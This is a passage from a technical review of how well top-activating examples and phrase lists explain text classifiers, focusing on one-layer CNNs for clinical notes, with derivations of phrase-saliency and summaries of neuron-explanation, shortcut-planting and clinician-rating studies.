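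For each explanation, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and checked whether it fit the explanation. If $E$ is the set of strings that fit and $A$ the set that activate the neuron,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

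The average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the strings that fit an explanation did not activate its neuron. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that activated a neuron did not fit its explanation. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to a mention of Wednesday but not to one of Thursday. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0, compared with 0.56 for the original pairs, so the explanations did contain real information.

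The original scores had missed these errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "2000 and 2001". If a share $r$ of texts contains "2001", the chance that the five random texts reveal the mistake is

$$1 - (1 - r)^5 \approx 5r$$

If one text in 1,000 contains it, this is about 0.5%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by testing whether evaluation methods detect explanations with missing or extra labels. Methods that use only highly activating inputs, or mix them with random inputs, failed this test.

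The same mistake is easy to make with an n-gram ranking, since the top of the list contains only phrases that activate the filter. It is easier to correct, though, because a reader can write 20 drinking phrases that are not on the list and compute their activations from the slot scores. "Activates" needs a stricter definition than "scores above zero", because accidental n-grams often score above zero too. The thresholds of Jacovi and colleagues are one option.

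Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their explanations suggest. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the one it has for the year 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. They tested both single neurons and groups. On most tasks, choosing neurons by the scores of their explanations worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked much better, but they found no task on which a single neuron was enough.

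This negative result depends largely on depth, because the later layers of a transformer can combine information from many neurons. In a one-layer text CNN, changing a filter's pooled value by 1 changes the class score by exactly the filter's output weight, so the effect can be read directly from that weight. With 300 filters, the effect may still be too small to change the predicted class.

Despite these results, Huang and colleagues accept that such explanations can help researchers explore hypotheses about a model, and that top activations give a rough idea of what it encodes. They object to using the explanations for decisions without knowing the error rates.

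*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Instead of using a written explanation, the study asked a language model for ten new texts resembling a feature's examples, and defined sensitivity as the share of these texts that activate the feature. Most of the 2,061 features tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

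Human judges rated 79% of the failed texts they saw "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for additional real examples, so flaws in the new texts do not explain the failures. The sample probably favours simple features, because Tian and colleagues cut the examples to about 20 tokens and excluded features that then stopped responding.

A text CNN gives some protection against such failures, because replacing a word with one that has a nearby embedding can change the activation only slightly. Changing the word order can change it much more. The invented alcohol filter has a pooled value of 3.5 for "Patient reports etoh abuse", from "reports etoh abuse", but only 2.0 for "Patient reports abuse of etoh", from "patient reports abuse". With the output constant of −2, the predicted probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.5. Another filter might make up the difference,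 but a reader would not learn of the problem from a list headed by "of etoh abuse".

### Activations below the top of the list

Top examples also cover only a small part of a unit's range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the top examples, which do not reliably predict them.

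*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes two cases of this in a BERT model that sorts news stories by topic. The strongest examples for one feature are about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones are about international conflict in general. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but a weaker example contains the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

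The usual defence is that these weaker activations matter less. Kerrigan and colleagues cite earlier work for this view and for the view that low activations are noisier, and they suggest giving high activations more weight when ranking features. Jacovi and colleagues' threshold experiment supports the defence for text CNNs, since removing about 44% of the pooled values did not reduce accuracy.

But an n-gram can rank below a filter's top ten and still score above the threshold. Suppose a corpus has 1,610 notes and each of a filter's ten highest-scoring trigrams occurs in only one note. Those trigrams then account for at most ten of the filter's 1,610 pooled values, or 0.6%. Most of the filter's effect on the predictions could come from lower-ranked n-grams that score well above the threshold.

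Dividing a unit's activations by size can reveal separate uses. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared masking whole neurons with masking only a range of their activations. For the first of six classes, both methods reduced accuracy on that class from 100% to about 8%. Masking whole neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 3.16, while masking a range raised it by 0.64. Much of the damage to general performance therefore came from masking activations that did not need to be masked to reduce accuracy on the class.

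However, the two patterns in the Yelp filter that Jacovi and colleagues analysed have overlapping activations, so activation ranges would not separate them; only the slot scores distinguish them.

Recent practice is to explain a feature using more than its highest-scoring examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the language model that writes the explanation up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. It then tests the explanation on a set that includes texts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Both methods would work for filters. The quarters should probably come from the pooled activations, since most n-grams in a long note never reach the output layer.

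Another difficulty with transformers is that words outside a snippet can contribute to its activation. Kerrigan and colleagues asked five PhD students to try their tool, which shows each top example as a short snippet. Pasting a snippet into the tool's test box did not always reproduce its activation, because the surrounding words were missing. This problem does not arise in a one-layer text CNN with fixed word embeddings, where a filter's activation depends only on the words in its n-gram.

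### Networks with random weights

If top examples look just as meaningful in an untrained network, they are poor evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with the Pythia models, transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

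- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the model with random numbers in place of all its weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control in which a word gets a new random embedding each time it occurs

A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature from its examples. To test the explanation, it judged whether marked tokens in a set of texts activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. High scores therefore required consistent embeddings but not trained weights.

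Randomised versions of the smaller models scored noticeably lower. This is consistent with what Bricken and colleagues found earlier, that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. A text CNN also has only one layer, but it has no component that mixes in distant words, so neither result shows how its untrained filters would score.

The features themselves did differ. Many of those from the randomised networks responded to a single word, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens:

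$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log_2 q_v$$

Here $q_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation in its top examples that falls on token $v$. If all of it falls on one token, $H$ is 0, and if ten tokens have equal shares, $H$ is about 3.3. Entropy tended to be lower in the randomised networks. In the trained networks it rose from layer to layer, and some features had both a high entropy and a good explanation. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores are not enough to show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

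For filters, low entropy would be a useful warning sign. Ten trigrams that all contain "etoh" are weaker evidence of a learned concept than ten different expressions for drinking. But pretrained embeddings can give even an untrained filter's list some variety, so the closest match in this experiment is the version that keeps the trained embeddings. A text CNN can be tested the same way with little work, by keeping the embeddings, replacing the filters' weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance, and ranking the n-grams in the same corpus again.

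### Planting a shortcut

The methods so far check whether an interpretation fits a unit. They do not show whether an explanation would reveal a spurious cue, because in real data nobody knows for certain which cues the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved this by planting the cue themselves:

1. Take a set of labelled texts and add 20% more examples, each with artificial tokens that determine its label.
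2. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts in which only the planted tokens predict the label. The first model should be right almost every time, and the second about half the time.
4. Apply an explanation method to the first model and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

They used film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token indicates the label. In the second, the token indicates the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. All the models passed the check in step 3: on the planted texts, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, and the others were 50% accurate. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on the original test sets by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points,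 so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the shortcuts.

Bastings and colleagues tested methods that give each word in a text an importance score. The table shows the methods' precision on long film reviews, which is the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They used the top token for the first shortcut and the top two for the others. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Method | Model | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
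|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Size of gradient | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

LIME masks random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. A method that worked for one model or shortcut did not always work for another. Gradient size worked best for BERT, but with the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens in the more complex shortcuts.

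Bastings and colleagues did not test a CNN, and these figures should not carry over to one. In a one-layer text CNN with ReLU, "gradient times input" is exact. For a word $x_t$ and class $k$, it equals

$$\nabla_{x_t} s_k \cdot x_t = \sum_{j} W_{kj} \sum_{s} w_{j,s} \cdot x_t$$

where the sums cover the filters with positive pooled values and the positions $s$ that the word occupies in their pooled n-grams. This is simply the word's slot scores multiplied by the output weights.

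The shortcuts would also behave differently in a text CNN. The network could easily learn the single token, which would then probably appear at the top of some filter's ranking. But the tokens in the other two shortcuts could be up to 50 tokens apart. When they do not fit into one window, max-pooling discards their order, so the network cannot reliably learn the ordered pair. A linear output layer also cannot make one token count only when a distant second one is present, because it only adds their contributions. An n-gram ranking may miss such shortcuts, but the network will miss them too.

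### Cues that nobody suspects

Planted tokens are easy to find for someone who knows what they are, but to be a source of hypotheses, top examples must also make a reader suspect a cue they don't already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with image networks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to pictures from one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes made it switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

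When the researchers knew the cue and tested for it, methods that highlight pixels and methods that test for named concepts could detect the tag and the stripes, but struggled with the blur. Someone who doesn't know the cue might inspect only images without it, and no method reliably revealed the fault in that case. Highlighting pixels also caused false alarms. On hand X-rays with a tag, one gradient method's output had a similarity of 0.65 to a perfect outline of the tag when the network relied on the tag, and 0.56 when it did not.

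In a second experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them had been warned about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
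| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty models, but people did not reject them. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

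An n-gram ranking avoids one of these problems. It covers every n-gram in the corpus, so a reader does not have to pick a document that happens to contain the cue. If the cue is a short phrase and some filter responds strongly to it, the phrase will appear near the top even if nobody was looking for it. In the newsgroup experiment of Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, for example, the names of people who posted there were prominent in the n-gram clouds. Names are obviously odd in a classifier for religion and atheism, much like a hospital tag on an X-ray. A phrase that seems to belong to the subject is more like the blurred background, because readers may see it on the list and not suspect it.

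## Clinicians' ratings of phrases from discharge summaries

Gehrmann and colleagues asked clinicians to rate phrases from their networks. Doctors can spot a phrase that does not belong on a list better than most readers can.

### Ten conditions and five kinds of model

The study looked at conditions that might bring patients back to intensive care repeatedly. Of the 1,610 discharge summaries, 728 came from 415 patients with at least three intensive-care visits within a year. The other 882 were a random selection from the remaining patients. Seven people labelled the summaries: two clinical researchers, four resident doctors and an intensive-care physician. Each summary took up to ten minutes, and the whole task took more than 500 hours. The labellers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for chronic neurological disease to 0.95 for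 depression.

Gehrmann and colleagues compared the CNN for each condition with four kinds of simpler model. Two were logistic regressions, one on counts of single words and one on counts of n-grams. The other two relied on cTAKES, a program that finds medical concepts in text, gives different wordings of a concept the same code, and detects negation. One used all the concepts in a note, and the other used only those that clinicians had chosen as relevant to the condition. These are some of the F1 scores on the test notes, as percentages:

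| Condition | CNN | Single words | N-grams | All concepts | Chosen concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 97 | 30 | 28 | 71 | 68 |
| Psychiatric disorders | 83 | 50 | 45 | 68 | 72 |
| Advanced heart disease | 75 | 44 | 55 | 58 | 65 |
| Chronic pain | 57 | 41 | 44 | 51 | 56 |
| Chronic neurological disease | 69 | 46 | 51 | 64 | 70 |
| Alcohol abuse | 81 | 67 | 59 | 83 | 82 |

The CNN had the highest score for eight of the ten conditions and was narrowly behind on chronic neurological disease and alcohol abuse. The published percentages for alcohol abuse fit a test set with 28 positive notes, of which the CNN and the model with all concepts each found 22. The CNN would then have had four false positives and the other model three, so a single note would explain the difference. The high score for obesity seems to be based on only about 20 positive notes.

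### What phrase-saliency measures

To find the phrases behind these predictions, Gehrmann and colleagues used a measure they call phrase-saliency. If the network gives a note the probability $\hat{y}$ and the correct answer is "yes", its error, or loss, is $L = -\log \hat{y}$. The phrase-saliency of an n-gram is the size of the gradient of this loss with respect to the filter's activation on it, after ReLU:

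$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial L(1, \hat{y})}{\partial c_i}\right|$$

The researchers took the highest values across all filters, went through all the notes, and kept the phrases with the highest saliency. They say saliency approximates how much a phrase contributed to a prediction.

The paper does not work out this gradient, but the following derivation needs only its published formulas. With $\hat{y} = \sigma(s)$, pooled values $p_j$ and output weights $W_j$ as before, the gradient is a product of three factors:

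$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -(1 - \hat{y}), \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial p_j} = W_j, \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial c_i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if filter } j \text{ pooled n-gram } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a pooled n-gram, this gives

$$S_i = (1 - \hat{y})\,|W_j|$$

and for every other n-gram the saliency is zero.

The activation does not appear in the result. It matters only through $\hat{y}$, and often in an unhelpful direction. If a filter has a positive output weight, a higher activation raises the predicted probability and so lowers the phrase's saliency. The invented alcohol filter, with its output weight of 1 and output constant of −2, shows the effect:

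| Note | Pooled trigram | Activation | Probability | Phrase-saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient denies any history of etoh abuse | of etoh abuse | 3.6 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Patient denies etoh abuse | denies etoh abuse (tied) | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Patient fell on left wrist | fell on left (tied) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Phrase-saliency ranks these trigrams in the reverse order of their activations. "Fell on left" comes first although it adds nothing to the score, because the gradient can be large even where the activation is zero.

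The absolute value also hides whether a filter raises or lowers the predicted probability. A filter with an output weight of −2 gives its phrases twice the saliency of a filter with a weight of 1 in the same note. A phrase that lowers the probability of alcohol abuse could therefore rank first in the list for alcohol abuse.

Within one note, $1 - \hat{y}$ is the same for all phrases, so only the output weights determine their order. The most salient phrase in every note therefore comes from the filter with the largest absolute weight, even when that filter has pooled an accidental n-gram. Across notes, a filter's phrase gets a higher saliency when the predicted probability is lower, 99 times as high at 0.01 as at 0.99. The filter's contribution to the score, $W_j p_j$, has none of these problems and is just as easy to compute.

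Most phrases in the published lists clearly concern the condition, so the lists look much better than one would expect from this formula. An earlier version of the study, *A Comparison of Rule-Based and Deep Learning Models for Patient Phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2017), may explain why. It contains the same phrases for heart disease and alcohol abuse but describes the measure as the "norm of the convolutional layer for positive predictions". Using only positive predictions would exclude most notes unrelated to the condition. It is unclear which description matches the calculation that produced the lists, so the derivation applies to the published definition but perhaps not to the listed phrases.

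### Cryptic phrases and irrelevant ones

The phrase "EF 20 30", from the list for advanced heart disease, looks meaningless to a layperson, but a doctor would read it as an ejection fraction of 20–30%. The study's definition of advanced heart disease includes patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less, so the phrase is a very direct sign of the condition.

The list for alcohol abuse includes "EtOH abuse", "heavy alcohol abuse" and "ETOH cirrhosis", but also "Consciousness Alert" and "Drug Reactions Attending". The last two are easier to read than "EF 20 30", but they have no obvious connection with drinking and look like pieces of a note template. The heart disease list also has some strange entries, such as "respiratory viral infection by DFA", which refers to a laboratory test for viruses.

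Both lists run from two-word to five-word phrases, counting punctuation marks as words, so an entry's position partly reflects its length. The first entry on its list, "Consciousness Alert", is therefore not necessarily the network's most important phrase.

Other phrases on the list are medically relevant but insufficient for the label. The definition of advanced heart disease says that a history of congestive heart failure (CHF), or of a heart attack treated with a bypass graft, is not enough, because both are too common. Yet the list includes "coronary artery bypass graft" and "CHF with EF". Gehrmann and colleagues explain that such phrases occur in many of the positive notes. A doctor might well find them convincing, even though a network that relied on them would flag too many patients.

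### The rating study

For the ratings, Gehrmann and colleagues took the five most relevant phrases for each condition from the CNN. For comparison, they took the five most relevant concepts from a model restricted to the concepts that clinicians had chosen. Clinicians rated these 50 phrases and 50 concepts on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **0:** unrelated to the condition
- **1:** associated with it in clinical experience, but not directly related (such as alcohol abuse for a psychiatric disorder)
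- **2:** related to it, but not a definite indicator (such as a medication)
- **3:** a direct indicator or very relevant (such as a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for advanced lung disease)

The raters saw only the phrase or concept and the name of the condition, and did not know which method had produced the phrase or concept. They gave 300 ratings, an average of three per item. The mean rating was 2.44 (standard deviation 0.89) for the CNN's phrases and 1.9 (standard deviation 0.97) for the concepts.

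Because the scale has only four points, these figures limit how the ratings can be distributed. If the standard deviations describe individual ratings, roughly 62% to 71% of the ratings for CNN phrases were 3, compared with 25% to 43% for concepts. Between 9% and 27% of the ratings for CNN phrases were poor (0 or 1). Most of the CNN phrases evidently looked to the clinicians like direct signs of the condition.

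Gehrmann and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00001 for the difference between the means. Their test treats all ratings as independent, although several clinicians rated the same phrase. Even if all the ratings of each phrase were identical, leaving only 50 independent values per method, the p-value would be about 0.005. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to which phrases happened to be on the lists.

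The cause of the difference is less clear, but the CNN's phrases may have scored higher partly because they included a little context. The phrases are verbatim text from the notes, while the concepts are standardised names, some as broad as "Heart", "Pain" or "Sodium". The clinicians commented that the phrases were specific and the concepts generic. They were impressed by "h o withdrawal" ("h o" stands for "history of") on the list for alcohol abuse. Some of the longer phrases for depression showed the word "depression" among other diagnoses, which they found more helpful than the word alone.

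### Plausible and faithful explanations

The ratings measure how convincing an explanation is to a person (plausibility), not how accurately it describes what the model computes (faithfulness). *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, a theoretical paper on biomedical decisions, treats the two as independent properties. It argues that medical explanations must be faithful, and that plausibility is important but not essential.

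A higher rating does not always mean a better explanation. Five phrases copied from the definition of each condition would probably get ratings close to 3, without anyone running a network. And if a network does rely on "Consciousness Alert", a faithful list has to include that phrase, which will lower the list's average rating.

All of the raters had helped to annotate the notes and knew the definitions of the conditions and this hospital's abbreviations, which would have made phrases such as "h o withdrawal" easier to recognise. Clinicians elsewhere might have found more of the phrases unintelligible. But knowing the definitions could also have made the raters stricter about phrases such as "coronary artery bypass graft". The study had no second group of raters to test either possibility.

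Without the surrounding sentence, even an expert cannot tell how a note used a phrase. "EtOH abuse" deserves a 3 by itself, whether the note says the patient or a relative has a problem with alcohol. The study also lacks a comparison with phrases from untrained filters or with the most common phrases in positive notes. Either comparison would show how much of the 2.44 depends on what the filters learned.

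### Explanations for single notes

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained models to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries, choosing from 8,922 codes. A physician then judged explanations for 100 predicted codes. For each code, four methods, one of which ignored the network, each picked a four-word phrase from the note. The physician saw each phrase with five words of context on either side, but not the name of the method that picked it.

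| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CNN with attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN with max-pooling | 36 | 13 |

(Attention is a way of weighting the positions in a text, which this network does separately for each code.)

The second method looks for the phrase most similar to the official description of the code. Its phrases give no information about how any of the models reached its prediction, yet the physician found them informative slightly more often than those of any other method. Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this method had an unfair advantage, because they left out the roughly 12% of cases in which no phrase resembled the description. Even so, a physician's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

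The max-pooling CNN, the type of network that Gehrmann and colleagues used, came last. Gehrmann and colleagues' phrases may have received high ratings partly because they were the five best for each condition from a whole collection of notes, whereas Mullenbach and colleagues needed a phrase from one particular note, which might not contain a good one. Mullenbach and colleagues also had a harder task, with thousands of codes, many of them rare.

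The method for choosing the CNN's phrases may have contributed too. Mullenbach and colleagues scored each position $i$ in a note by adding up the output weights of the filters that had pooled their n-gram there:

$$\alpha_{ik} = \sum_{j \,:\, \text{filter } j \text{ pooled n-gram } i} W_{kj}$$

Unlike phrase-saliency, this score keeps the signs of the weights, so a filter with a negative weight for code $k$ lowers it. But it leaves out the activations. Suppose three filters with output weights of 0.5 pool the same phrase with activations of 0.1, and another filter with a weight of 1 pools a different phrase with an activation of 4. The first phrase gets the higher score, 1.5 against 1, although it contributes only 0.15 to the prediction and the second contributes 4. The phrases shown to the physician may therefore not have been the ones that contributed most to the network's predictions.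 With a single rater and 100 codes, the gap of five between the CNN and logistic regression could also be due to chance.

### Lists that only the researchers read

Few studies of other clinical CNNs have asked clinicians for ratings. Miotto and colleagues published 20 examples of n-grams that counted towards acute low back pain and sorted them by type. Seven name the diagnosis, such as "acute LBP flare". Four name related conditions, five mention medication, and four are recommendations, such as "RTW full duty quick" (RTW means "return to work"). On Gehrmann and colleagues' scale, a medication such as the muscle relaxant "cyclobenzaprine" would get a 2, because it is related to back pain but does not prove it.

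Miotto and colleagues saw the treatment phrases as a possible starting point for new guidelines, but using them this way without further checks would be risky. The network learned to recognise notes about acute back pain, and a drug name can help with this simply because doctors often prescribe the drug. Its place on the list does not show whether the drug works.

Obeid, Dahne and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and Predicting Intentional Self-Harm in Electronic Health Record Clinical Notes*, trained a similar CNN but did not inspect its filters' highest-scoring phrases. They listed words unusually frequent in the notes of patients who had harmed themselves, such as "suicide", "attempt" and "overdose". This list describes the notes, so it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

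Obeid and colleagues trained the network on billing codes, but human reviewers found that 16 of 100 patients with a code for self-harm had not harmed themselves on that occasion. The notes for 14 of these 16 mentioned past self-harm. The best CNN's precision was 0.98 when tested against the codes and 0.83 against the reviewers' labels. A phrase list might have been useful here. Phrases such as "history of" near the top of the filters' rankings would have suggested that the network was responding to earlier episodes, though this would still have needed a test.

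### Newer evaluations

More recent studies have mostly evaluated explanations of language models, but they help to show what clinicians' ratings measure. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, asked 28 clinical experts to rate explanations of a model that estimates the risk of psychosis from interviews. All the formats were based on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from individual words. These are some of the mean ratings for interpretability, on a scale from 1 to 5:

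| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most important sentence for a symptom | 4.25 |
| Chart with a written summary | 4.32 |

The ratings almost doubled between the first and last formats, although the explanations came from the same source. Presentation alone can therefore produce a much larger difference in ratings than many comparisons between models find. This is a reason to be careful with the comparison between CNN phrases and cTAKES concepts, which differed in both presentation and underlying model.

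Results from small panels are also uncertain. In *TT-XAI* (2025), three specialists compared two sets of explanations for long hospital stays, without knowing which method had produced each set. One set came from the full discharge notes and the other from prompts with added keywords. The keyword version averaged 3.15 out of 5 and the full-note version 2.58, but only two of the three specialists preferred the keyword version.

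*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. Medical professionals marked the evidence for each code in 150 discharge summaries. The researchers compared this evidence with the 200 words or word parts that had the highest attention weights in each of three coding models. Even when matches counted regardless of their position in the text, the F1 scores were only 6.5% to 8.8%. Evidence selected by Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model, scored 37.3%.

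The choice of 200 words partly explains the low scores, since the professionals marked only about 13 per code on average. But the selected words mattered to the models' predictions. When the best of the three models was given only these words, its precision fell by only 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Gemini's evidence was much more plausible, but it was not involved in the coding models' predictions.

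Testing faithfulness does not require clinicians. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a language model that predicts long hospital stays from discharge summaries. For 20 summaries, they deleted the ten highest-ranked words one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions but changed little after the third or fourth. Deleting random words had a weaker, more gradual effect. The same test on Gehrmann and colleagues' phrases would have shown which of the five phrases for each condition the network relied on.

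Clinicians can also test an interpretation instead of rating it. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained a sparse autoencoder for a medical search system and gave five medical experts written descriptions of 30 of its features. For each feature, the experts read a new passage and estimated whether it would activate the feature. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. A description that sounded sensible but did not match the feature would have led them to wrong answers. The experts would probably do worse on typical features, because the researchers drew the 30 from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

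A larger version of the experiment used a language model in place of the experts. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real activations when it was given a written description or a list of characteristic words, but only 0.31 when it was given the feature's top examples. The top examples led to the worst predictions on all six data sets. For a text CNN, a similar test could show clinicians a filter's top ten n-grams and ask which of two new phrases gets the higher activation, with the correct answer calculated exactly from the slot scores.

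## How clinical phrases mislead and how to test them

A doctor who reads a filter's top phrases can wrongly accept a phrase that predicts the label only in the notes being studied, reject an odd-looking phrase that is a reliable sign of the condition, or accept a plausible phrase that hides what the filter responds to.

Odd-looking words are often local abbreviations. In *What's in a Note?*, Boag, Doss and colleagues (2018) trained linear classifiers on the words in intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III. The word with the largest weight for a planned admission was "sda", which probably stands for "same-day admission". The top words for an urgent admission were "ew" and "er", for emergency ward and emergency room. But the words that predicted a short stay in intensive care included "valuables", and those for a medium stay included "the" and "this". Boag and colleagues saw little relation between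 such words and length of stay. "Valuables" might come from a form that lists patients' belongings, or it might be there by chance, and we can't tell which from the list of words alone.

The phrase "abuse crack cocaine, EtOH" is on the alcohol abuse list that Gehrmann and colleagues published. Most clinicians would probably accept it because it mentions alcohol ("EtOH"), but much of its activation might come from "crack cocaine", in which case the filter partly responds to drug use. In a one-layer network, the slot scores would show how much each word contributes to the activation.

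Spurious phrases are harder to detect, because no calculation on the network can show whether a phrase will predict the label elsewhere. Ordinary testing also tends to miss them, since the test notes usually come from the same hospital as the training notes.

### Negation, relatives and past events

The invented alcohol filter misses the negation in "Patient denies any history of etoh abuse", where it pools "of etoh abuse" with a score of 3.6. "Father had a history of etoh abuse" gets the same score from the same trigram. Widening the filter to five words, the most that Gehrmann and colleagues used, would not solve the problem, because "denies" through "abuse" spans six.

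Another filter could pool "denies any history" and have a negative output weight. Because a linear output layer only adds contributions, this filter would lower the score by the same amount whatever the patient denies, even for a patient who drinks heavily but denies any history of seizures.

Dai and Jonnagaddala (2018), in *Assessing the severity of positive valence symptoms in initial psychiatric evaluation records*, found such cases among their models' errors. They trained CNNs and three other kinds of model to grade symptoms related to reward-seeking, such as those of mania and substance abuse, as absent, mild, moderate or severe. The models misclassified one patient with mild symptoms who had talked about a son's bipolar disorder. Every model misclassified the same 18.9% of the records with severe symptoms. Some of these records described another person's symptoms or the patient's earlier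 ones, or contained several negations. Dai and Jonnagaddala did not count how many errors each problem caused, but they expect software that recognises sections and negations to help.

*NSIDDx* (2026) reports 26 cases in which a diagnostic system treated a symptom the patient had denied as a positive finding. The system even matched "No remarkable family history" to hereditary fructose intolerance.

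Labels sometimes mix past and present. *Before the Labels* (2026) found markers of past events in 27.8% of the passages it examined that annotators had labelled as present suicidal ideation. The paper predicts that a classifier trained on these labels would flag too many historical mentions, but does not test this. If the prediction is right, a phrase such as "history of" could rank higher because of how annotators labelled the notes.

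### Headings, templates and copied text

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck et al., 2026) cites a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which clinicians had written only 18% of the text, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. Many phrases in an n-gram ranking may therefore be ones that nobody wrote about the patient.

Suppose a form includes the question "Any history of etoh abuse?" and the clinician enters "No". The invented filter pools "of etoh abuse" from the question whatever the answer, so every patient scores at least 3.6. If a doctor also wrote "heavy etoh abuse" (3.5) for another patient, that phrase wouldn't raise the patient's score, and the filter's output would no longer distinguish the two patients. The filter's n-gram ranking would still begin with a sensible phrase, so the ranking wouldn't reveal the problem.

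The psychiatric records that Dai and Jonnagaddala used were full of such questions. The researchers replaced each question with a short code, numbered in order of appearance, and compared the models before and after. They numbered the four grades from 0 to 3 and measured the mean absolute error, averaged over the grades so that each counted equally:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=0}^{3} \frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{i \in D_j} |\hat{g}_i - j|$$

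Here $D_j$ is the set of records with the correct grade $j$, and $\hat{g}_i$ is the predicted grade for record $i$. These are the results of cross-validation on 433 records:

| Model | Full questions | Short codes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.747 | 0.716 |
| Support vector machine | 0.724 | 0.643 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.679 | 0.660 |
| CNN | 0.734 | 0.694 |

The CNN's error fell by about 5%. Most of the improvement came from the severe records, where the error fell from 0.916 to 0.813, while the error on moderate records did not change. All four models improved, so the wording of the questions evidently hurt performance. The reason is less clear, because the codes remove misleading words but also shorten the text and shrink the vocabulary. The CNN in this comparison had filters one word wide, so the result doesn't directly show how template phrases affect wider filters.

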